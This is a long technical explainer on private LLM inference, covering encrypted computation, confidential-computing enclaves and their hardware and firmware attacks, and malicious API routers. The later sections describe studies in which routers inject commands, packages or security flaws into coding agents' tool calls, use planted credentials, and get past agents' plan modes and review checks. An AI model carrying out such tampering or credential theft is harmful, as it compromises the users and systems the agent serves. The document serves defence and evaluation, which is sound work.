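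The table compares encrypted and ordinary inference with 128-token prompts. Jayashankar and colleagues measured the ordinary times for prompts on one accelerator of the same type. The 0.008 seconds for generation is a rough estimate of how long an A100, an older accelerator, takes to read 16 GB of weights from memory.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Encrypted | Ordinary | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
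| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, prompt | 8 B200 | 43 s | 0.02 s | Checked on multiple-choice questions |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, prompt | 8 H100 | 25.3 s | 0.03 s | 0.035% error in final hidden states |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, prompt | 1 H100 | 366 s | 0.03 s | Perplexity 12.67 → 12.79 |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B, one new token | 1 A100 | 97 s | 0.008 s | Perplexity unchanged at 8.83 |
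| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one new token | 1 A100 | 311 s | 0.008 s | Perplexity up 1.6% |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one new token | 1 H100 | 544 s | Not given | Different token at some steps |

Fan and colleagues measured perplexity with the polynomials but without encryption, so their figure leaves out the errors that encryption adds. The generation times are less certain than the prompt times. Yu and colleagues, like *Cachemir*, got them by adding up timings of separate parts of the model. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented *Cachemir*'s method in their own software, a token took 8.2 minutes instead of 1.6.

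In most systems the server can't read the scores for the next token, so the client has to decrypt them, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back, once for every token. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses each token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. Processing the prompt alone took 4,630 seconds with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. Letting the client choose would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token.

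Homomorphic encryption needs little communication once the clinic has uploaded a set of special keys, typically 10 to 50 GB for a machine-learning model. With Jayashankar and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext is at most about 24 MB.

### What sharing between servers costs

Early MPC systems progressed rapidly from Iron, which ran a model with 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, to SIGMA, which reached 13 billion in 2024. Between them came MPCFormer in 2023, which combined approximations that take little computation with distillation, as *SharedRequest* (2026) describes. Das and colleagues found only two larger systems since SIGMA, and neither is conventional: one runs a model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and the other encrypts only part of the computation.

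They also projected how long three well-known designs would take to run a 70-billion-parameter model, the size in the clinic's example. An ordinary provider needs tens of milliseconds per token for such a model.

| System | Who computes | Per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Per token, 70 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, plus a dealer that supplies keys | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB |
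| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | The client and one server | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB |

SIGMA's times leave out the keys. These would total 1.4 TB per query for a 70-billion-parameter model and take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. With BumbleBee, the clinic would be one of the two parties, and moving 18 GB over a 100-megabit internet connection would take 24 minutes, however fast the computers are.

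The systems differ too much to rank properly. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Only seven of the systems kept the model's calculations exact.

Newer designs are faster, but still slower than computing on unencrypted data. *EncFormer* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption for matrices and MPC for the functions that are awkward to compute that way. It was 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier hybrids, with almost no loss of accuracy on selected language tests. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses models that run only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Increasing the model's size 63-fold increased its running time only 15.2-fold. The choice of experts reveals something about the token, so the system has to hide that choice from the server as well.

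### Servers that collude or change the result

If servers A and B compare their shares, they recover the 7 immediately, and the clinic has no way to notice. Many MPC systems therefore assume that the servers don't collude. Choosing two separate companies isn't enough if both rent machines from the same hardware host, because the host could read both shares. The clinic avoids this risk if it is one of the two parties, or if it uses homomorphic encryption and keeps the only key. With homomorphic encryption, it also has to avoid revealing the raw decrypted numbers to the provider, for example in an error report, because a known attack can use them to recover a CKKS key.

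Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assumed honest-but-curious parties and only four allowed for malicious ones. A malicious server can change a result without being able to read it. If server B returns 39 instead of 38, the clinic computes 36 instead of 35 and sees nothing wrong. A server that holds shares of the model's final scores could add a large number to its share of the score for "yes", and the doctor might then read that ibuprofen is safe.

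Homomorphic encryption doesn't prevent model substitution either, as Jayashankar and colleagues acknowledge. The provider holds the weights and can run any model it likes on the ciphertext. It also has a stronger motive than usual to substitute a smaller model, because doing so saves far more when every prompt occupies eight accelerators for half a minute.

*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) says that the data can stay private when a malicious party breaks the protocol, for example by refusing to send its messages. A proof that assumes honest-but-curious parties doesn't cover other deviations, which may be more dangerous.

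MPC systems can detect tampering by attaching a tag to every shared number. Suppose each tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, 9, and the servers hold only shares of the key and the tag. The correct result, 35, then has the tag 35 × 9 = 315, which is 12 modulo 101. A server that changes the result to 36 must also add 9 to the tag, making it 21, but it doesn't know the key. It would guess right about once in 100 attempts, so real systems use much larger numbers. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) reports that systems that stay secure even when most parties are malicious are about ten times less efficient than those with weaker guarantees. That figure comes from research on image-recognition networks and could be different for a language model.

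Tags show that the servers processed the shared numbers correctly, but a provider could still have supplied a cheaper model's weights at the start. Detecting this requires a commitment to the right weights and a check, such as a zero-knowledge proof, that the provider used them.

### Jobs that suit encrypted inference now

All of these systems are too slow for a doctor who needs an answer during an appointment. At the speeds *Cachemir* and Yu and colleagues report, a 100-token reply from Llama-3-8B would take between 2.7 and 8.6 hours, plus the time to process the prompt.

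Jobs with a short input and a single result are more realistic. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using encrypted computation to estimate disease risk from genetic data, screen bank transactions for money laundering, find relevant documents for a lawsuit and check secret source code for flaws. They ran BERT, a model with about 110 million parameters that is suited to classifying text, in 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. Its accuracy on a test of logical inference was 69.3%, the same as without encryption.

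Large collections are still slow and expensive to process. At 8.8 seconds each, 100,000 passages of 128 tokens would take about ten days on one eight-accelerator machine. With Llama-3-8B, they would take about 50 days. Even on You and colleagues' faster system, each Llama prompt would cost about 11 cents at $2 an hour per H100.

Anyone can download BERT and Llama-3-8B, so a customer that wants to keep its data private can usually run them on its own machine without encryption, which is much faster than computing on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption is more useful when a provider, such as a company with its own disease-risk model, won't release its weights and the customer can wait a minute for a single number.

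## Running the model in hardware that proves what it runs

Encrypted inference could take hours to answer the doctor's question, while an enclave takes about as long as an ordinary server because the model inside it computes on readable data. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software on the machine from accessing it, including the system software that the hardware host controls. But the clinic has to trust the company that made the processor.

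On servers, an enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that the host's software can't inspect. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel also has an older technology, SGX, which protects single programs.

### A private session, step by step

Suppose the inference provider runs its model in an AMD confidential virtual machine. Before any patient data leaves the clinic, the two sides go through these steps:

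1. When the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash, m, is called the measurement.
2. The software inside generates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave, and anyone may have the public key, pk.
3. The clinic's assistant sends a nonce, n, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The security processor writes a report containing m, its own firmware version v, and H(n, pk), a hash of the nonce and the public key. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
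5. The assistant checks the report.
6. If every check passes, the assistant encrypts the question and the five notes so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

The assistant accepts the report only if the signature traces back to AMD's root key, m equals a published value, v is recent enough, and the hash matches the nonce the assistant sent and the key it is about to use. The nonce prevents the provider from replaying a report from before it tampered with the machine. If the hash didn't also cover the key, the provider could pass along a genuine report from an untampered machine and read the notes on another one.

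Binding the key to the report may not be enough. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines these checks with an ordinary encrypted connection. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine while the client's checks still indicated a legitimate one. The attack works because the client checks which software is running but not which server it has reached.

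### Adding the accelerator and the weights

The processor's enclave doesn't cover the accelerator, where most of the model's arithmetic happens. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre accelerators have their own confidential mode. The accelerator produces a signed report about itself, and the software in the virtual machine checks it before the two set up an encrypted channel. The H100 protects its memory by blocking outside access rather than encrypting it, and the memory chips sit in the same package as the accelerator's own processor.

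The measurement doesn't automatically cover everything on disk. In Cai and colleagues' design, it covers the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a small program that verifies the rest of the disk. The inference program then hashes the model's weights and won't run if the hash differs from the expected value.

If a model is published, anyone can compute the correct hash from the supplier's files. A 4-bit copy of the clinic's model has a different hash from the 16-bit original, so this check would expose the substitution that customers find hardest to notice. If the model is secret, outsiders have no file to compare, and the hash shows only that the provider runs the same weights every time. That would catch a later switch but not a cheaper model used from the start.

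### Known code can still be harmful

Attestation proves the identity of code, "not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. A provider could write a program that loads the right model, answers correctly and sends a copy of every patient note to an outside server. If the provider published that program's measurement, every check in the session would pass. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, similarly distinguishes protecting the environment from protecting the program inside it. An attacker can exploit a bug to take over the inference program just as easily in an enclave.

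Someone therefore has to read the code, and the clinic needs to know that the same code is running. A reproducible build makes it possible to check this. The provider publishes its source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. Ordinary builds of the same source often differ because compilers insert details such as the time of day.

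Even with reproducible builds, a provider could show auditors a clean version and serve a different one to a targeted customer. To prevent this, the provider records the measurement of every release in a public, append-only log, and the clinic's assistant rejects any measurement that isn't there. A provider that wanted to spy on the clinic with a modified version would first have to publish that version's measurement. Malicious releases can be logged too, so the log deters abuse only if somebody examines new entries.

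The amount of code matters because customers need to be able to review it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their attested router, AEGIS, to 851 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon. A model server also needs an operating system, accelerator drivers and a large inference program, and few customers could review all that code.

### Services that people use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device checks that the servers' software appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the servers remotely, and the software is designed to keep no data from a request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to steer a chosen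 person's requests to a server that someone has tampered with.

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it. It has also released the source code of some security components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. It offers rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. Most of the code is available only in compiled form, so outsiders can inspect what runs but can't rebuild it from source. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that future Apple models would be based on Google's Gemini, but that Apple's AI features would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

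Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPU accelerators alongside AMD processors with encrypted memory. Outsiders had less to examine at launch than with Apple's system. The main evidence was a technical brief and a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The review found that a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses could have revealed who they were in some conditions. NCC Group concluded that the design strongly limited exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

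That qualification applies to Apple too. Both companies design the hardware, write the software and own the keys behind the attestation. Their systems protect well against a curious employee or an unannounced policy change, but much less against the whole company acting together.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta launched in 2025, summarises unread messages and suggests replies. It uses confidential virtual machines and accelerators in confidential mode from outside chipmakers, so Meta doesn't control the root keys. Requests go through a third party's relay, and the app checks the server's measurement against a log that another company keeps. Meta said it would give researchers the software images. SC Media lists Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the systems affected by the diversion attack.

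These three services serve their owners' apps, so the clinic can't point its assistant at them. It could use a specialist provider instead. Tinfoil, an American start-up, runs published models on Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode. It publishes its enclave software and logs each release, and the customer's own program can do the checking. Edgeless sells a similar service, Privatemode, which is built on Contrast, so a customer should ask how the company has dealt with the diversion attack. Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s, in which the clinic could install a model and software of its choice.

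In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design study for confidential inference. The study described how to protect both customers' data and the model's weights, but it was not a service customers could buy.

| Service | What outsiders can check | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Compiled releases, public log, some source code | Apple as a whole |
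| Private AI Compute | Technical brief and NCC Group's review at launch | Google as a whole |
| Private Processing | Log kept by a third party, software images for researchers | The chipmakers, or Meta through physical access |
| Tinfoil | Source code, release log and attestation, from the customer's own program | The chipmakers, or whoever has physical access |

### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without the enclave.

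| Requests at once | Wait for first token, without → with | Tokens per second, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 → 71 ms | 117 → 99 |
| 64 | 68 → 79 ms | 971 → 943 |

A busy provider cares most about the last figure. Producing 943 tokens in the time that 971 used to take raises the cost of each token by 971 ÷ 943 − 1 ≈ 3%. With a single user, the increase is about 18%. The doctor would wait 6 to 11 milliseconds longer for the first word, too little to notice.

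In a 2024 benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models and long texts, where the accelerator spends more of its time calculating. Most of the extra time went into encrypting data sent between the processor and the accelerator. Several of the researchers worked for Phala, which sells confidential computing. The clinic's model needs two accelerators, and protecting the traffic between them could add overhead that a test on one accelerator doesn't measure.

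Even the larger of these overheads is far smaller than the 97 seconds per token that the fastest homomorphic system took to run the same model.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

The hardware host owns the building where the enclave runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that in a typical cloud, the same company also runs the machine's system software. AMD's design does not trust the company as the operator of that software, but it does trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware.

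In 2025 researchers showed that such tampering had become cheap. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Technologies | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Readable SGX memory; a break of AMD's attestation |
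| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestation |

DDR5 is the newer type of memory, used in current servers. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works, and the WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

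The first three attacks exploit repetition in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that while the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and learn what content each one represents. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say SGX dropped this to allow more protected memory, which grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. The clinic's 140 GB model would not have fit in the older design.

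Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. With a key from one Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software running with no protection at all. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. One program they ran this way was a front end for a language model. In the clinic's session, the assistant's checks would all pass, and it would then send the patient's notes to an ordinary server whose operator could read them. If the client accepts any genuine chip, the attacker needs to open up only one machine, which can be anywhere in the world.

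DDRop works because the processor can check that data in memory is properly encrypted but not that it is the latest version. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data. On Intel TDX, this let them read another customer's virtual machine and give a machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

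The chipmakers regard these attacks as outside the protection they promise. Intel (2025) said that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for Battering RAM or WireTap. It recommended an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and it kept the same position after the DDR5 attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said it plans no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

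De Meulemeester and colleagues found that Intel's integrity mode only partly protects against DDRop. It stops an attacker from reading other customers' machines but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own machine, so the attacker could still deceive the clinic.

The practical defence is to know where the machine is. Intel advises customers to find out who physically protects the machines they rely on, and notes that owners can identify their own machines by their certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only particular processors in known data centres. *TEE Anchor* proposes a system in which organisations vouch for their machines.

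Enclaves therefore protect the clinic best when the company it distrusts doesn't have physical access to the machines. If a small provider rents servers from a large cloud company, an enclave can keep the provider out, and the clinic needs to trust only the cloud company's guards and technicians. If the provider keeps the servers in its own building, a dishonest owner can break the enclave with $159 in parts, some skill and a few minutes alone with a server.

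### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access to the machine, so enclaves are supposed to prevent them. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a host that controls the system software interferes with AMD's protections as they start up. The host can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines or forge their attestation. The same researchers had already broken SEV-SNP through the same part of the chip.

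Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the way AMD separates old firmware from new. Each chip contains a secret root value, s₂₅₅, from which it computes a chain of others by hashing:

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on.

Firmware version 20 receives s₂₀ and uses it to derive the signing key. It can compute s₁₉ by hashing s₂₀, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₂₁. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to forge a report from a newer, repaired version. But on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin extracted the root value, which let them forge reports for any version, including ones AMD hadn't yet released. They started from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details.

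Updating the firmware doesn't help once an attacker has the root value, because they can compute the new keys too. A cautious client would reject all Milan processors.

### What a host can learn by watching

A side channel reveals information through a program's effects on the machine rather than through its output. A tokenizer, for example, looks up pieces of text in a table, and the entries it reads depend on what the doctor wrote. The research tool TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, down to blocks of 64 bytes. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as already known and out of scope for its own SEV-SNP.

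Some side channels reveal the data directly. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers fragments of a confidential virtual machine's data from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used values. AMD did issue a CVE for this attack.

Traffic also reveals information, even if the chip has no flaws. Xie and colleagues list what their router's host still learns, including the length and timing of the request and answer and the number of tokens. Many services send an answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the content of each packet but not its size. If every packet has 100 bytes of overhead, one carrying " warfarin" is 109 bytes long and one carrying " no" is 103. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used sequences of packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' answers and infer the topic of 55%. Providers can prevent this by padding packets to a fixed size or sending several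 tokens together, which slightly increases bandwidth use or delay.

### Questions to ask a vendor

A clinic considering an offer of "confidential inference" can ask:

- Does the encrypted connection end inside the enclave, or at a router or other server in front of it?
- Does the clinic's own software check the attestation before it sends anything, or does the vendor only display a certificate on a web page?
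- Which processors and firmware versions does the check accept, and does it reject those with known breaks?
- Does the attestation cover the accelerator, and does it show that the accelerator belongs to the same machine?
- Does the measured software check the hash of the weights, and does that hash match the files the model supplier published?
- Can an outsider rebuild the software from source and get the same measurement? If not, who has examined it?
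- Does every release appear in a public log that the vendor can't rewrite, and does the client refuse releases that don't?
- What leaves the enclave apart from the answer, such as error logs, stored caches or requests to other services?
- Who has physical access to the machines, and does the client accept only machines at known sites?
- How has the vendor responded to the diversion attack, TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior?
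- If the enclaves are full or a check fails, does the request stop, or does it go to an ordinary server?
- Does the service disguise the length and timing of its answers?

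## Stopping an intermediary from changing what an agent does

An enclave can't protect an answer once the answer leaves it. If the enclave's encrypted connection ends at a router instead of the clinic, the router can read the answer and change it. The most dangerous part to change is the tool call, because the clinic's assistant acts on it.

Suppose the model notices the warfarin prescription, advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. Its response contains text for the doctor, which explains the advice and mentions that a draft prescription is ready. It also contains a tool call in a fixed format:

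save_draft(patient: 4471, drug: "paracetamol", dose: "400 mg")

The assistant checks that the tool call's format is valid and runs the matching function, but it cannot check that the model wrote the call. If the router replaces "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen" in the call and leaves the text unchanged, the call is still valid. The doctor then reads good advice while the assistant saves a draft for the wrong drug. A doctor who reads the draft before signing it may catch the error. But many agents can carry out tool calls without asking anyone, and a coding agent's tools can run any command on a programmer's computer.

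### What 428 routers did

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps harmful commands from damaging anything outside it. Its tasks required it to run commands, install software packages and edit files. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs.

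The researchers also baited the traffic with monitored credentials for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the key to a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's command or package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took the cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free routers that altered tool calls did so selectively. One made no changes during the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only in sessions where the agent ran them without approval, and only for projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten requests could have missed the changes.

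### Why 9 of 428 is not a rate for all routers

The nine routers that altered tool calls make up 2.1% of the sample, but the sample represents only part of the market. Crosley notes that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that most of the free ones used two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues didn't test established services such as OpenRouter, routers that companies run for their own staff, or invitation-only services. They also counted routers rather than requests, so a router with a million users counts the same as one with ten.

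The sample could contain more malicious routers than the tests found. The tests would have missed a router with a trigger they didn't set off, or one that copied a credential but hadn't used it.

The sample of paid routers is especially small. Even if the researchers had picked the 28 at random, one bad router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of credential theft among them is weak evidence too. If paid routers used stolen credentials as often as free ones did, the chance of seeing no case in 28 would be

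(1 − 17/400)²⁸ ≈ 30%.

### How honest routers get drawn in

A router may buy its access from another router, which may buy from a third. The customer chooses only the first, and any router further along can read and change the traffic. In Crosley's example, a Taobao reseller, a larger aggregator and OpenRouter are between the customer and the company that runs the model.

In the first of two experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

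The second experiment used badly secured relays as decoys. They drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, then became part of working routes that carried other people's traffic. They handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking the user, so a hostile relay could have run its own commands on the users' computers. An honest router that bought access through such a relay would have exposed its customers to the same risk.

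Attackers also target the software that honest operators use. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular open-source program for running a router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Crosley describes a separate flaw that let any user of a LiteLLM router make it send its provider keys to a server of the user's choice. Updates released in August fixed that flaw. *InferD* (2026) reports that an imitation LiteLLM router, set up as a trap, received 601 requests carrying code that collects credentials. A clinic that runs its own router has one fewer company to trust, but it has to install security updates promptly.

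### Altered code that still passes its tests

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tests reveal a harmful change, using real bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Each bug came with public tests that show whether a repair works. The researchers added a hidden security check, then had a router they controlled insert a vulnerability into the model's repair.

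They used 12 bugs and five models, which gave 60 cases. The altered code failed the hidden check in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% when the router was honest. The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases where the public tests still passed, but its detailed results give a pass rate of only 51.7%. The share of cases with both a failed security check and passing tests must therefore lie between

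69.0 + 51.7 − 100 = 20.7% and 51.7%.

The result was clearer on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed their public tests contained the security weakness.

In one Django case, the model wrote a line of code that makes text from untrusted users harmless before a web page displays it. The router replaced it with a line that treats the text as already safe, so a visitor could plant malicious code in the page. All the tests passed, and the agent, Claude Code, reported that the repair was verified.

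The problem extends beyond programming. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten different roles, the router misdirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks, ranging from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Prompt injection, which uses malicious instructions to persuade the model, succeeded on 42.6%. Luo and colleagues caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the router acts after the model has answered and doesn't need to persuade it.

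*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports a test of four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers inserted 400 harmful tool calls into three programming tasks, one call per run. The agents blocked none of them, even in some of their more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, tells the model not to change any files, but that instruction has no effect on a call the router adds later. Some agents ask a model to review risky calls, but they sent those review requests through the same router. The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions.

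The agents' task success rate fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so a programmer might not notice anything unusual.

### Checks on the customer's own machine

The clinic can add checks to its assistant without help from any other company. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds on artificial examples.

A policy gate blocks any action that isn't on a list of allowed actions. For a coding agent, the list names the websites the agent may download from and the packages it may install. The gate stopped all 1,000 simple attacks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. It stopped none of the attacks when the attacker knew about the gate and adapted to it.

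Anomaly screening scores each tool call for unusual features. It flagged 89.0% of simple attacks and about half of the evasive ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 calls a day. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless calls, screening caught only 43.5% of the simple attacks.

A log of every request and response, at about 1.26 KB per entry, can show after an incident which sessions went through a bad router and which passwords the clinic has to change, but it doesn't prevent the incident.

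Allowlists did worse on the more varied attacks in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, stopping between 31% and 44% of them. The allowlist covered only websites and packages, and some attacks, such as writing faulty code into a file, needed neither. Separate language models, which the researchers reached directly instead of through the router, stopped between 39% and 64% of the attacks. Depending on the model, between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless.

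In the clinic's case, a list of permitted drugs would let the altered prescription through, because ibuprofen is a common drug. Screening would probably miss it too. Checking each draft against the patient's other prescriptions would catch the interaction with warfarin, and the clinic should do this anyway because models make mistakes too. This check wouldn't catch a switch to a drug that is safe with warfarin but useless for back pain.

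None of these checks can keep secrets from the router, which has already read the request.

### Signatures on tool calls

The assistant could recognise an altered call if the provider signed the original. Luo and colleagues designed a scheme for this called sign-c. It adds one small program at the provider and another on the customer's machine:

1. The provider's program puts the model's tool calls into a standard form.
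2. It hashes and signs them with a private key that the router doesn't have.
3. The router forwards the response and the signature.
4. The customer's program repeats the calculation on the tool calls it receives, and lets the assistant act only if the signature matches.

The signature covers

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))),

where s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request, c is the set of tool calls, κ puts each into standard form and H is a hash function. Including s and t stops the router from reusing a genuine call from an earlier turn.

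The standard form matters because honest routers often reformat responses. A router might list the dose before the drug, which changes the text of the call but not its meaning. A signature on the exact text would then fail, but κ gives the same result for both versions. If the router replaces "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen", κ(c) changes, the signature no longer matches, and the assistant doesn't save the draft.

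The router might remove the signature. To guard against this, the customer's program has to know in advance that the provider signs its responses, so that it can reject unsigned ones. It also has to get the provider's public key through a channel the router doesn't control.

Sign-c rejected every altered tool call in Luo and colleagues' tests and accepted all 694 honest responses in one benchmark. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to responses that took a median of 17.8 seconds, or about 0.0167%. The same delay would add about 0.3% to a one-second response. The tests didn't cover routers that reassemble streamed answers or convert one provider's format into another's.

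A more serious limitation for the clinic is that sign-c doesn't sign ordinary text. A router could leave the tool call alone and change the advice, so that the doctor reads that ibuprofen is safe. Sign-c has an optional encryption layer that would prevent this by hiding the body of the message from the router, and it would also hide the patient's notes.

*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses routers that add standard instructions to requests. It combines the provider's signature with zero-knowledge proofs that the router chose an eligible model and added only approved text, without revealing the router's private rules. Verification adds about 4 seconds to each response if the router chooses a model each time, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps the same model throughout a conversation.

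### Whether large providers sign their responses

No large provider appears to sign its responses today. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider signing tool calls in April 2026. In August, Flores (2026) published a draft standard for signed responses, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, and knew of no provider that signed any. In October, Yao and colleagues still had to assume in their design that providers would sign their responses.

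Signing takes only a key pair and a few milliseconds per response, but providers may have little to gain from it. Signatures mainly help people who buy through intermediaries, and a provider might prefer those people to buy from it directly. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that protections must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and proposes introducing them in stages that each bring an immediate benefit.

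A standard also has to specify which parts of a response a signature covers. Under Flores's draft, the provider signs the exact content of a response that arrives all at once. For streamed responses, the draft gives two example formats that cover the text but not tool calls. A provider that adopted either format unchanged would protect the doctor's advice but not the draft prescription.

### A router that can't read the traffic

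AEGIS, the attested router that Xie and colleagues built, works without the provider's help. The part that handles messages runs in an enclave, and the customer's program checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything. The enclave then passes the request to the provider and returns the response, both unchanged. It can send requests only to addresses fixed in its attested code, so the operator can't divert them to its own server.

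The operator's ordinary software still manages accounts and billing but has no access to the text. In the clinic's case, the operator could block the response, but it couldn't change "paracetamol" to "ibuprofen" because it would have only encrypted data. AEGIS protects the advice and the patient's notes in the same way.

To test whether an AI system could review AEGIS's 851 lines of trusted code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

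AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same router without an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

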